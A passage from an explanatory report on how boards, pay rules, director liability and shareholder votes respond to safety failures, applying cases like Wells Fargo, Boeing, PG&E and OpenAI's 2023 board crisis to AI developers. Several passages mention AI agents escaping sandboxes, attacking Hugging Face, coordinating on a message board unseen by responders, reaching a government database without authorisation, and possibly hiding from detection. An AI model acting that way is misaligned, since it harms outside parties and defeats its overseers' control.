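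Senators from both parties attacked chief executive John Stumpf at a hearing on 20 September, and several demanded that the bank take back executives' pay. A week later the independent directors cancelled unvested share awards worth about $41 million for Stumpf and $19 million for Tolstedt. Neither received a bonus for 2016. Stumpf resigned in October.

The directors then commissioned an investigation. The *Sales Practices Investigation Report*, which they published in April 2017, faulted Stumpf for reacting too slowly and Tolstedt for playing down the problem to the board. Based on these findings, the directors recovered another $28 million from Stumpf, from an award paid out in March 2016, and cancelled Tolstedt's outstanding stock options, worth about $47 million. Stumpf lost roughly $69 million in all and Tolstedt $67 million. Including cuts for other executives, the total exceeded $180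 million.

The two executives lost $136 million, of which only $28 million had already reached them. The board could take the rest by refusing to hand over shares or honor options. It could have taken more if it had acted earlier, because some awards had paid out after the *Los Angeles Times* exposed the sales practices in December 2013.

The bank also ended product sales goals for its branch staff in October 2016, which addressed the incentive behind the false accounts more directly than any clawback. But its wider problems continued. In 2018 the Federal Reserve barred it from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017 until it improved its governance and controls, and lifted that limit only in June 2025. In December 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau ordered it to pay $3.7 billion over failures in car loans, mortgages and deposit accounts. This record suggests that taking money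 from two departed executives left many of the bank's problems unresolved. It does not prove that the clawbacks failed to deter anyone, because some of the conduct behind the 2022 order predated them.

### Boeing

On 5 January 2024, a panel called a door plug blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 minutes after Alaska Airlines Flight 1282 left Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US air accidents, found that the plane had left Boeing's factory without the four bolts that should have held the plug in place. The Federal Aviation Administration grounded similar planes and stopped Boeing from increasing 737 production. Airlines complained publicly, and some of their chief executives asked to meet Boeing's board without its management. In March, Boeing's chief executive, Dave Calhoun, announced that he would leave by the end of the year.

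Calhoun declined his 2023 bonus, which had a target value of about $2.8 million. Boeing still reported total pay of $32.8 million for him that year, up from $22.6 million, because it had granted most of that pay in shares before the accident.

Boeing also reduced the value of its top executives' share awards for 2024 by about 22%, matching the fall in the share price after the accident. This was less severe than it sounds because it only removed a windfall. A company usually sets an award in dollars and divides by the share price to get the number of shares, so without the reduction, the 22% fall would have given each executive about 28% more shares. With it, they received roughly the number they would have received if the accident had not happened, and they still stood to gain if the price recovered.

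The more substantial change was to the annual bonus formula, which covers managers and many other non-union employees. Previously, financial results had determined 75% of the award and operational measures the other 25%. For 2024, Boeing based 60% of the commercial aircraft division's score on safety and quality. In the defense and services divisions, operational measures still counted for 25%, but they now consisted entirely of safety and quality measures. Employees also had to complete safety training to qualify for a bonus.

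Boeing's 60% weight is far more than Microsoft's 10%, and it applies to people who decide whether an aircraft moves to the next stage of assembly with work unfinished. The FAA has since become somewhat more confident in Boeing, and in October 2025 it raised its limit on 737 MAX production from 38 to 42 a month. But FAA inspectors had been in Boeing's factories throughout that period, and the company had also replaced its chief executive and slowed its production lines, so nobody can say how much the bonus formula contributed.

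Boeing had been through this before. After two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, the board removed chief executive Dennis Muilenburg, who forfeited some share awards but left with about $62 million in stock and pension benefits. Losing his job and part of his pay did not prevent the manufacturing failures that his successor faced. (A shareholder lawsuit over the crashes put pressure on the directors themselves, a separate matter from pay.)

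### PG&E

California made safety a condition of executive pay at PG&E, the state's largest electric utility. In November 2018, a worn hook on one of the company's transmission lines broke and started the Camp Fire, which killed 85 people and destroyed most of the town of Paradise. PG&E filed for bankruptcy in January 2019, facing tens of billions of dollars in wildfire claims.

That summer the company asked to pay 12 executives bonuses worth about $11 million if they met their targets, most of which concerned safety. Fire victims objected, and the bankruptcy judge, Dennis Montali, refused the request, saying the executives should not need extra money to do what their jobs already required. This basic objection to safety bonuses applies equally to an AI developer that pays its chief executive extra for keeping test systems contained.

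California took a different approach in Assembly Bill 1054, which became law in July 2019. The law created a fund of about $21 billion to help pay for damage from future wildfires caused by utility equipment. To get the fund's best terms, a utility needs a state safety certificate each year. When a fire starts, the state presumes that a utility with a valid certificate acted reasonably, unless someone raises serious doubt, and limits how much the utility may have to repay the fund. One condition of the certificate is that the state approves how the utility pays its executives.

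The pay plan must promote safety as a priority and use measures that the state can check and enforce. The law explicitly allows, but doesn't require, a utility to base all incentive pay on safety and to pay none if its equipment causes a catastrophic fire that kills someone. New executive contracts must limit guaranteed cash and provide a significant part of pay as awards that depend on long-term performance, which the executive must wait at least three years to receive.

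The law governs how pay is structured but doesn't limit the amount. Patti Poppe, who became PG&E's chief executive in January 2021, received about $51 million that year, most of it in share awards tied to her hiring. In July 2021, a tree touching a PG&E power line started the Dixie Fire, which burned nearly a million acres.

PG&E's record has since improved, according to its own figures. It changed the settings on its lines so that the power cuts out within a tenth of a second when something touches them. The company reported that in 2022 this reduced ignitions on the affected lines by 68% from the 2018 to 2020 average. The new settings probably explain the improvement, and safety-linked pay may have encouraged managers to adopt them despite the outages they cause. But the company also faced criminal convictions, closer supervision and the threat of losing its license. State oversight has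 not always been strict, however. In 2022 the California State Auditor found that officials had approved utilities' wildfire plans despite serious deficiencies.

### What happens to pay after cyberattacks

Four prominent cases can't show what boards usually do, because companies that recover large amounts of executive pay attract attention. *Risk Management, Firm Reputation, and the Impact of Successful Cyberattacks on Target Firms* (Kamiya, Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2021) compared listed US companies that hackers breached between 2005 and 2017 with similar companies that weren't breached. It examined the share price, sales, the board's attention to risk and the chief executive's pay.

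After an attack, boards tended to cut the chief executive's bonus and weaken the risk-taking incentives in the rest of the pay package. The researchers did not find a matching rise in chief executives losing their jobs. Nadella's smaller bonus and secure position therefore look typical.

Boards are so mild partly because shareholders lose little. When hackers took customers' financial information, the company lost about 1.1% of its market value on average. Attacks that did not expose such information had little measurable effect. A board that answers mainly to shareholders has limited reason to dismiss a successful chief executive over a loss of that size, even if customers suffer far more.

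The consequences may fall on someone more junior than the chief executive. In *The Impact of Information Security Breach Incidents on CIO Turnover*, Banker and Feng (2019) found that chief information officers, who run a company's computer systems, were about 72% more likely to leave after a breach caused by a deficiency in those systems. Breaches due to human error or outside fraud had no such effect. Boards evidently try to distinguish failures that an executive could have prevented, though they may also find it convenient to blame a specialist. At an AI developer, the equivalent would be the head of security or testing, who may have asked for a delay that the chief executive refused.

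Both studies are observational, so neither can establish whether the penalties made later breaches less likely. Companies that suffer breaches differ from those that don't, and a bonus can fall because the business did badly for other reasons.

### Safety measures and injury rates

Many mining, energy and manufacturing companies base part of executives' bonuses on workplace injuries. Research on pay and injuries provides stronger evidence that financial pressure causes harm than that safety bonuses prevent it. In *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety*, Caskey and Ozel (2017) matched US workplace injury records with analysts' profit forecasts. Injury rates were roughly 5% to 15% higher in companies that just met or narrowly beat the forecast than in companies that missed it or beat it comfortably. A likely reason is that managers trying to meet the forecast increased workloads or cut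 safety spending. A bonus with a small safety component and a large profit component could easily encourage the same behavior.

Injury counts also depend on people reporting injuries. In *Better OSHA Guidance Needed on Safety Incentive Programs*, the US Government Accountability Office (2012) estimated that a quarter of US manufacturers had programs that rewarded workers for safety. Experts told the office that rewards for low injury rates could discourage reporting, whereas rewards for attending training or pointing out hazards were less likely to do so. These programs cover workers, but executives have even more influence over what the company records.

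### Bebchuk and Tallarita's criticism

The legal scholars Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita consider most such pay measures a mistake. *The Perils and Questionable Promise of ESG-Based Compensation*, their 2022 paper, covers the companies in the S&P 100, an index of very large US corporations. Slightly more than half used environmental, social and governance (ESG) measures in chief executives' pay, mostly in the annual bonus.

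Their first objection comes from the economics of multitasking, which studies people with several duties, only some of which an employer can measure. If a bonus rewards one measurable duty, the employee shifts effort toward it and away from the rest. For example, if a company rewards its chief executive for reducing employee injuries but ignores pollution that harms its neighbors, the people it affects could be worse off overall even if injuries fall. Similarly, an AI developer that rewarded quick containment of runaway agents might neglect the slower work of finding out why they misbehaved.

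The second objection is that a vague safety goal can become a way to pay executives more. Directors are often too generous to chief executives, so outsiders need to be able to check whether a bonus reflects real performance. Bebchuk and Tallarita found that in almost every case the companies disclosed too little for anyone to do so. Microsoft's 140% security score raises this concern because it increased Nadella's bonus by $300,000, compared with a score of 100%, on evidence that shareholders can't fully assess.

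The main empirical reply to the claim that social and environmental pay criteria only enrich executives is *Corporate Governance and the Rise of Integrating Corporate Social Responsibility Criteria in Executive Compensation* (Flammer, Hong and Minor, 2019). The study followed S&P 500 companies from 2004 to 2013 and compared each company before and after it added such criteria. Toxic chemical emissions fell by about 9%, which should not have happened if the claim were true, and the companies' market value rose by about 3% relative to their assets.

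This result weakens the claim that such measures do nothing, but it doesn't settle the argument, because a company that adopts a pollution target has probably decided to reduce pollution anyway and may have bought cleaner equipment in the same year. Emissions are also among the easier outcomes to count, so the multitasking problem could remain in areas that the researchers did not measure. In PG&E's case, a public agency reviews the measures, which is a practical answer to the objection about secrecy. An AI developer could partly address that objection by publishing its safety targets in advance and having an outside evaluator score them.

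### What applies to AI developers

Injuries are a much better basis for pay than catastrophes because they happen often enough to show whether safety has improved. Suppose a manufacturer has 1,000 injuries a year and reduces the underlying rate by 10%. Random variation would typically move the annual count by about 30, so a fall of 100 is good evidence of improvement. Now suppose an AI developer has a 1% chance of a catastrophic accident each year, and careless testing doubles it to 2%. The chance of ten years without an accident falls only from 90% to 82%, so the careless executive would most likely still receive a full safety bonus every year for a decade.

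A good record on common accidents can also hide the danger of a rare one. Transocean owned the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, which exploded in April 2010 and killed 11 people, nine of them Transocean employees. The company still told shareholders that 2010 had been its best year for safety, based on the rate and potential severity of incidents across its fleet, and paid its executives part of their safety bonus. After public criticism, the executives donated the money to a fund for the victims' families.

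AI developers do have events frequent enough to count, such as the sandbox escapes that preceded the Hugging Face attack. A committee could base executive pay on how often agents get past their restrictions, much as Boeing bases it on manufacturing quality. But nobody yet knows how well such events predict a catastrophe. An AI system capable of causing one might also be good at avoiding detection, so recorded escapes could fall while the danger grew.

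Losses of this size would be significant for hired executives but not for founders. Stumpf's $69 million loss would be serious for most chief executives, but it is about 0.3% of what Dario Amodei's Anthropic shares were worth at the IPO price. The $5.5 million Nadella gave up is less than 0.03%. At OpenAI, Sam Altman has almost no pay to cut.

A board has to attach the safety condition to hired executives' share awards, which make up most of their pay. If Microsoft applied its 10% security weight to Nadella's $50 million target share award as well as his bonus, the amount at stake would rise from $750,000 to $5.75 million. Wells Fargo's experience is a reason to delay paying those awards for several years and to let the board cancel them for poor supervision as well as fraud. Such terms would matter far more to Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, whose options vest over several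 years, than to its founders.

California's approach has an advantage at companies where one person or group controls the votes. PG&E needs the state's approval of its pay plan to get better protection against wildfire costs, whatever its shareholders prefer. A government could offer AI developers a similar exchange, for example by limiting their liability if an agency approves their executive pay. Founders would benefit too, because lower liability would protect the value of their shares. But an accident would also cost them less, and a pay rule that barely affects a founder would do little to offset that.

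## What boards can do, and what directors are liable for

Cutting pay is one of a board's milder responses to a safety incident. Directors can also demand information, commission an outside investigation, create a safety committee, delay a release or dismiss the chief executive. Most of these steps require only a majority vote of the directors at a meeting, so getting the votes is rarely the main obstacle. The directors also have to find out what happened and need employees who will carry out their decision.

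### A board's powers after an incident

In Delaware, the legal home of OpenAI, Anthropic and most other large US companies, a single director can inspect company records without a board vote, for any purpose reasonably related to her job. But she has to know what to ask for. For example, questioning the leaders of OpenAI's incident response on 6 July 2026 would not have revealed the agents' message board. Outside directors work part-time and usually have no technical staff of their own, so they depend on management to interpret what they find.

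A board normally needs a majority vote and a budget to open an outside investigation. A law firm then interviews employees and reads internal messages, which can take months. Wells Fargo's directors published their report about seven months after the bank settled with regulators. It matters who picks the firm and sets the scope of its work, since executives under investigation have an interest in both. The board can keep the findings private because communications between lawyers and clients are generally confidential.

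A board can create a safety committee by majority vote and give it some of the board's authority. Listed AI developers have mostly added AI to the work of existing committees. Microsoft's environmental, social and public policy committee covers responsible AI, while its audit committee covers cybersecurity. Meta divides similar work between its audit and risk committee and a privacy committee required by a 2019 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission. Alphabet's audit and compliance committee has traditionally overseen major risks. Anthropic's safety and risk committee is closer to a specialist body. These committees mainly receive reports and advise the full board, whereas OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can halt a release itself.

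To work well, a board's safety committee needs regular reports on near misses as well as accidents, and staff who can bring it bad news without the chief executive's permission. Creating a committee is not enough to prevent accidents. Boeing's board created one in 2019, after two fatal crashes, and a door plug still blew out of one of the company's planes in 2024.

A majority of the directors can order management to delay a release if they know it is coming. OpenAI's directors learned of ChatGPT's November 2022 release on Twitter, according to former director Helen Toner (Hetzner, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, 2024). A board can prevent this by requiring its approval to release any model above a certain level of capability. It will still rely on the company's own researchers to judge whether the model is safe, and those who know the model best may also be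 the most eager to release it.

Dismissing the chief executive also takes only a majority of the board in most companies, though a contract may entitle the executive to severance. At Meta and SpaceX, the chief executive controls most shareholder votes, so he could replace directors who tried to dismiss him. No shareholder could overrule OpenAI's board in 2023, but it still reinstated the chief executive it had dismissed.

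### OpenAI dismisses Sam Altman

At that time a nonprofit board controlled OpenAI's for-profit business. *Inside OpenAI's controversial plan to abandon its nonprofit* describes the directors' fiduciary duty as owed to humanity, not to shareholders. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to the business without getting a seat on the board.

Three directors had left earlier in 2023, leaving six: chief executive Sam Altman, board chair and company president Greg Brockman, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three outsiders, Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. Sutskever and the outsiders had four votes, a majority. On a full board of nine, the four would have needed one more vote.

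Their main complaint was that they could not trust what Altman told them. Toner told the Swiss broadcaster SRF, in *Ex-Verwaltungsrätin von OpenAI Helen Toner über Folgen von KI*, that the board was not getting the information it needed to do its job. Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member* lists examples she had given in 2024. By her account, Altman did not tell the board about the ChatGPT launch or his ownership of the OpenAI Startup Fund, gave it inaccurate information about safety processes, and lied to other directors while trying to push her off the board.

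These allegations differ in seriousness. *OpenAI Helen Toner Speaks* reports, following a request for clarification, that Altman withheld information about the fund and the launch but did not lie about them. Sworn testimony later supported the allegation about safety processes. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that former chief technology officer Mira Murati testified in May 2026 that Altman had wrongly told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety review. Murati did not believe he was telling the truth.

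She was testifying in Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's change into a for-profit company. Sutskever told the same court that he had spent months gathering evidence of what he considered a pattern of deception and poor management (Gold and Delouya, *There was a 'morale boost' when Elon Musk left OpenAI*, 2026). When Musk's lawyer confronted Altman with the accusations of dishonesty, Altman mostly said he was not aware of them or asked for the specific testimony. The jury rejected Musk's suit (Tabios, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026), but the verdict did not settle whether the board had been right to fire Altman.

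Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, described the dispute differently. Two days after the firing, he told colleagues in an email that Sutskever had been "increasingly at odds with his boss" over various issues. Internal Tech Emails published the message in *The fate of civilization is at stake* (2026). Scott wasn't on the board, and a personal rift would explain Sutskever's vote better than it would explain the other three directors' votes.

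The four directors fired Altman on Friday, 17 November 2023. Sutskever told him on a video call at noon and said the board would announce it shortly. Minutes later Sutskever told Brockman that he had lost his board seat but could stay on as president, according to Znews' *Cuộc họp 15 phút sa thải Sam Altman*, a Vietnamese account of the calls. In its statement, OpenAI accused Altman of not being "consistently candid" with the board but gave no examples. Brockman resigned that day, and several senior researchers followed him. Microsoft had learned of the decision only minutes before the public did.

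The board made Murati interim chief executive. She pressed the directors for a fuller justification and said she wanted Altman to stay in the job, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Over the weekend she worked to bring him back. The directors discussed a merger with Anthropic, but it did not happen. Late on Sunday they replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming company Twitch. Hours later Satya Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group at Microsoft.

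On Monday the employees published an open letter threatening to follow Altman unless the directors resigned and reinstated him. They said Microsoft had promised all of them jobs. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on Bloomberg. Murati signed first. Sutskever also signed, although he had told Altman he was fired three days earlier, as 中国企业家杂志's *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026) recounts from journalist Karen Hao's book on OpenAI.

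Many employees had money at stake. OpenAI had been arranging for them to sell shares to investors at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, and the crisis put the sale in doubt. Microsoft's offer of jobs let them threaten to leave without risking unemployment.

Late on Tuesday the two sides reached a deal. Altman returned as chief executive but not as a director. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, joined as chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined as a director.

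The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate the firing, and OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024. WilmerHale attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety. It found that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". Altman then rejoined the board. Toner and McCauley criticized OpenAI for giving so little support for its conclusion about Altman's conduct. OpenAI did not publish the full report, so outsiders still can't check that conclusion against the later testimony.

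### Why the removal failed

Many critics blame OpenAI's board for firing Sam Altman without a convincing explanation or a plan for the reaction. Journalist Kara Swisher called it "a clod of a board", as quoted in Gary Marcus's *Kara Swisher, Sam Altman, and the OpenAI Board*. Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella, testifying in 2026, called its handling of the firing "amateur city". Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticizes OpenAI, defends the directors and argues that later evidence has supported their doubts about Altman's honesty. Both views could be right, because a board can have good reasons for a decision and still carry it out badly.

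Toner has said that the directors kept their plans secret because they expected Altman to work against them as soon as he found out. That does not explain why they stayed silent after the vote. WilmerHale found that the board had not expected to destabilize the company. Toner remembers this a little differently and said in November 2026 that the directors had known it would be painful.

McCauley's account gives more weight to money and to Microsoft. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* (2026) notes that the firing coincided with the employees' share sale. McCauley testified that the board reversed its decision once staff sided with Altman and Microsoft worked to restore the old arrangement. By her account, better public relations might not have saved the decision, because Microsoft had given employees somewhere else to work.

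Murati has consistently said that she acted to prevent a collapse, and she told the court that OpenAI had been at "catastrophic risk of falling apart". According to 凤凰网科技, Toner said in a deposition that Murati was watching to see which way the wind was blowing without realizing that she herself was the wind. Toner argued in 2024 that many other employees had believed their only choices were Altman's immediate return or the end of the company, and that some were afraid to oppose him.

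We can't measure how much each of these mattered. But Murati and Sutskever had both supplied evidence against Altman, then turned against his firing within days. If the board couldn't keep the support of its own witnesses, it had little chance of persuading hundreds of employees who had heard no evidence. Securing Murati's support and publishing a few specific examples on the first day would have required little of the directors, though Microsoft might still have won by offering everyone a job.

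Toner would vote the same way again, according to Infobae's *Exdirectora de OpenAI advirtió que las empresas de IA usan esta tecnología* (2026). When her interviewer asked whether Altman is trustworthy, she replied that people are in a bad position if their hopes for the future depend on one person being trustworthy. She wants different structures that involve more people. The events of 2023 partly support that view, since the board had left itself no way to act on its doubts about Altman except to remove him.

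A board responding to a public safety incident would have a reason to act that employees already knew about. OpenAI's directors lacked that advantage when they fired Altman, because their case rested on many small episodes, each of which he could explain away.

### The duty of oversight

During the crisis, a company lawyer warned the directors that they could breach their fiduciary duty if OpenAI fell apart. Toner considered this an attempt at intimidation, as Robison reported in *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced* (2023). But directors who make a deliberate decision are fairly safe from liability. Under the business judgment rule, Delaware courts do not second-guess a decision that directors made in good faith, with reasonable care and without a conflict of interest, even if it ends badly.

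The duty of oversight covers harm that the board did not choose but might have prevented by paying attention. It comes from a 1996 case about Caremark, a health care company that paid about $250 million over allegations of illegal payments to doctors. The judge, Chancellor William Allen, held that directors must try in good faith to make sure information about legal compliance reaches them. He also called breach of this duty "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win on.

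Under the Delaware Supreme Court's decision in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), directors are liable if they completely failed to set up a system for reporting and controlling risks, or if they had one but consciously failed to monitor it, for example by ignoring red flags. In either case, the plaintiff must show that the directors knew they were not doing their job. A board that tried to oversee the company but did it badly has not breached its duty of oversight.

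Most claims fail because plaintiffs can't show that directors acted in bad faith. Alleging carelessness isn't enough, because Delaware lets a company's charter protect directors from damages for breaches of the duty of care, though not for bad faith. Nearly all large companies use that option.

Procedural rules stop many other claims. A shareholder must normally ask the board to bring the suit itself. To sue without asking, she has to show that at least half the directors couldn't judge the request impartially, usually because they face a substantial likelihood of liability themselves. She needs specific facts to show this before she can question any witnesses.

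Directors may escape liability even when their oversight was poor, as they did in the SolarWinds case. Russian hackers hid malicious code in the company's software, which up to 18,000 customers then installed. Two board committees were responsible for cybersecurity, but according to the complaint neither reported to the full board about it for more than two years before the attack. In 2022 the Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed the suit because the company had a reporting system, though a poor one, and the plaintiffs had not shown that the directors acted in bad faith. The court also doubted that directors should be liable when criminals harm the company and the company itself has broken no law.

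Claims against directors are stronger when the board has ignored the main danger of its business. In 2015, ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. The company's managers had received positive tests for the bacteria, but the board had no food safety committee and no regular process for discussing the subject. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a claim against the directors proceed. Because the company made only ice cream, its survival depended on food safety, and the directors had to make some effort to monitor it.

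### The case against Boeing's directors

Boeing's shareholders relied on the same reasoning after the 737 MAX crashes of October 2018 and March 2019. In September 2021 Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn let their claims against the directors proceed. At that stage she had to assume the complaint's factual allegations were true.

The complaint said the board had no system for learning about safety problems. No committee was specifically responsible for airplane safety, the directors did not discuss it regularly, and no rule required management to report on it. Executives briefed the directors on production schedules, but management decided whether to tell them about safety. Employees' warnings did not reach the board.

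The first crash was also a red flag. The directors treated it largely as a public relations problem and a legal risk, and accepted management's assurances that the plane was safe. In February 2019, the month before the second crash, they decided to put off any internal investigation until regulators had finished theirs.

The plaintiffs used the board's own statements to show bad faith. Lead director David Calhoun, who later became chief executive, had told reporters that the board met quickly after the first crash and considered grounding the plane. The complaint alleged that the board did neither. Zurn inferred from these statements that the directors knew what they should have done.

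The directors settled the case before trial for $237.5 million without admitting wrongdoing, and Boeing agreed to appoint a director with aviation safety experience and an ombudsperson for employees with safety concerns. The settlement was about 1% of the more than $20 billion that grounding the 737 MAX cost the company.

### How the test might apply to the Hugging Face incident

A shareholder suing over the Hugging Face incident could argue that keeping AI agents contained matters as much to OpenAI as airplane safety does to Boeing. But she would struggle to claim that the board had no system for overseeing safety, because the SSC already existed. She would need to show that the committee did so little that it was only a formality. Its minutes might show whether, and how often, its members asked about containment.

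An argument based on red flags depends on what the directors knew and when. The clearest early warning was the port sweep of 27 June. Nothing published shows that any director heard about it before the attack. If none did, they could say they had no warning to ignore. If some did, their response before testing resumed on 7 July would matter most. The gap between the on-call staff and the board is evidence of a bad reporting system, but SolarWinds also had a bad reporting system, and the court dismissed the claims against its directors.

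SolarWinds' directors could also say that criminals had attacked their company. OpenAI's own agents carried out the attack, so a plaintiff could argue that its directors had a duty to control the source of the harm. It is less clear whether OpenAI broke the law, because US computer crime law generally requires intent and nobody at the company told the agents to break in. A derivative suit would also have to show a loss to OpenAI itself, such as fines, legal costs or lost business, and not just damage to Hugging Face.

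By late July the board had its own equivalent of Boeing's first crash. In November 2026 four advocacy groups listed further incidents in a lawsuit against OpenAI, Anthropic and three other developers. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges, for example, that an agent gained unauthorized access to an Australian government health database. Such incidents would help a shareholder most if they happened after July and the directors had done little in between. OpenAI's directors could point to the plan of action in the company's August report. (The advocacy groups are suing the companies, not their directors, and their claims remain unproven.)

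### Suits over AI and the fight over records

News coverage up to late November 2026 mentions no derivative suit over the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's largest owners are the Foundation, which appointed the directors who would be the defendants in such a suit, and Microsoft, OpenAI's business partner.

Alphabet's shareholders have sued its directors, accusing them of ignoring red flags that the company was unlawfully training AI models on creative works, images and voiceprints, as Eslinger reported in *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags* (2026). The shareholders point to the many lawsuits over copyright and biometric data that resulted. The suit is closer to the original Caremark case than the Hugging Face incident is, because it concerns alleged lawbreaking that costs the company money.

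Shareholders have won settlements in earlier suits against AI developers' boards. In 2025 Alphabet settled a derivative suit over antitrust violations by agreeing to spend $500 million on compliance over ten years and to create a separate board committee for risk and compliance. That July, Meta's directors settled a suit over users' privacy on the second day of trial, for an amount later reported as $190 million. Neither case was about the safety of AI models, but both suggest that shareholders can win money or new oversight if they get past a motion to dismiss.

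Shareholders now find it harder to gather evidence before suing. Boeing's shareholders used their right to inspect company records to obtain more than 630,000 pages before they sued. In March 2025 Delaware narrowed that right. Shareholders can now usually see only formal documents, such as board minutes, materials that directors received and annual financial statements. To get other records, such as emails, they must show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the records are essential to their purpose. They might therefore never see an executive's message warning of runaway agents if it wasn't included in the board's papers.

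The change could occasionally help plaintiffs, since courts can infer that a board never discussed safety if its minutes never mention it. A careful company can prevent that inference by recording a short safety discussion at every meeting, even if the directors learn nothing from it.

The same law made it easier for companies to protect deals with controlling shareholders from challenge, which matters more for conflicts of interest than for oversight. Texas, where SpaceX is incorporated, has gone further by letting listed companies, since May 2025, require a shareholder to have a minimum stake of up to 3% before bringing a derivative suit. At a company worth $1 trillion, a 3% stake would be $30 billion, more than most pension funds could put into a single stock.

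### Who pays when directors are sued

Directors who lose or settle rarely spend their own money. The company usually pays their lawyers during the case, and it can also cover their losses (indemnify them) if they acted in good faith. Delaware makes an exception for derivative suits, where the company can cover legal costs but generally not a settlement or judgment. Otherwise the company would be reimbursing directors for money they had paid to it.

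Directors' and officers' insurance fills that gap. The Side A part of a typical policy pays when the company can't indemnify the directors. Boeing's insurers paid its $237.5 million settlement. Policies usually exclude deliberate fraud and similar misconduct, but the exclusion applies only after a final judgment. Directors and plaintiffs therefore both have a strong reason to settle before trial, because after a finding of deliberate misconduct the plaintiffs could be left to collect only from the directors themselves.

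In *Outside Director Liability* (2006), legal scholars Bernard Black, Brian Cheffins and Michael Klausner found only 13 cases in 25 years in which outside directors of US public companies had paid anything out of their own pockets. Two of these followed the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. The later Boeing settlement fits the pattern of outside directors rarely paying personally.

Insurers could still make boards more careful by charging more when oversight is weak or by demanding better controls. But when Tom Baker and Sean Griffith interviewed people in the industry for *Ensuring Corporate Misconduct* (2010), they found that insurers did little to monitor how their clients were governed. Directors mainly face lost time, depositions and damage to their reputation, which may matter a good deal to someone who sits on several boards.

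Insurance may be less dependable for AI. In late 2025 the insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an exclusion for claims arising from AI, including claims against directors. Anthropic warned in its IPO filing of a catastrophic incident that no insurance would cover, according to International Business Times. If such exclusions spread to Side A cover, directors of AI developers would have much more of their own money at risk. They might watch testing more closely, or experienced candidates might decline to join the board.

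## How investors press on pay and governance

How investors can press a developer depends mostly on whether its shares are publicly listed. Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, SpaceX and Anthropic must put some decisions to a shareholder vote. But one class of Alphabet's shares carries no votes, and at most of these companies the founders can outvote everyone else. OpenAI has no public shareholders. Its investors have the rights they negotiated when they invested, and they can refuse to invest more.

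### Votes on pay and directors

Shareholders nearly always approve executive pay in say-on-pay votes. Boardroom Alpha's *2026 Proxy Season Scorecard* (2026) counted 1,108 such votes at US companies up to 21 May 2026. Average support was 92.3%, and shareholders rejected executive pay at only six companies, compared with 10 to 16 over the same months in each of the previous three years.

Companies must hold a shareholder vote on executive pay at least once every three years. Microsoft holds one every year, but Alphabet and Meta have held theirs every three years. Meta's last vote was in 2025, so its shareholders may have to wait until 2028 to vote on what its executives earned in 2026.

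A weak say-on-pay vote can change executive pay even though the vote is only advisory. Sasso, Conlon and colleagues (2026), in *Shareholder Engagement Responses to Adverse Say-on-Pay Votes*, examined 14 large US companies where support had fallen below 80% in 2025. The casino company PENN Entertainment, which got 37% support, cut its chief executive's target share award by $7.87 million, or 41%. Western Union cut its chief executive's bonus by an additional 30%. Goldman Sachs, which got 66%, decided its pay program needed no changes and explained it at greater length. All 14 companies got more support in 2026, though companies picked for an unusually bad year would tend to improve anyway.

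Most of the complaints Sasso and colleagues describe were about the size of awards or about one-off grants, and some remedies tied pay more closely to financial results. L3Harris, a defense contractor, removed "strategic goals" from its annual bonus formula and kept only financial measures. Salesforce gave its top executives stock options that depend partly on revenue from Agentforce, its AI agent product. Investors who prefer hard financial targets could push an AI developer to shrink the safety part of a bonus.

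Votes against directors have more effect, because at most large US companies a director who gets less than half the votes must offer to resign, although the board can refuse. Boardroom Alpha found 18 such defeats among 8,167 votes on directors. Shareholders also use these votes to protest about pay. At Goldman Sachs, support for Kimberley Harris, who chairs the compensation committee, fell from 95.1% to 73.6% after the committee approved $47 million for the chief executive. After an AI safety incident at Microsoft, investors could oppose the head of the committee that covers responsible AI. At Meta or SpaceX, the founder could re-elect a director in that role on his own.

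Large funds own shares in thousands of companies and can't study every ballot, so many buy voting recommendations from proxy advisers. The two main ones are Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis. ISS automatically opposes directors who miss more than a quarter of their meetings, and under that rule support for one director of the electronics manufacturer Sanmina fell from 98.7% to 56.9%. ISS can also oppose directors for serious failures of risk oversight, but it can't apply that rule automatically to an AI incident, because someone has to judge whether the incident amounts to such a failure.

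### Shareholder proposals about AI

A shareholder proposal asks the board to do something, often to publish a report, and the board can usually ignore it even if a majority votes in favor. SEC rules have allowed shareholders to submit a proposal after holding $25,000 of stock for a year or $2,000 for three years. Someone who bought shares in Anthropic's IPO would therefore have to wait until at least November 2027 to submit one.

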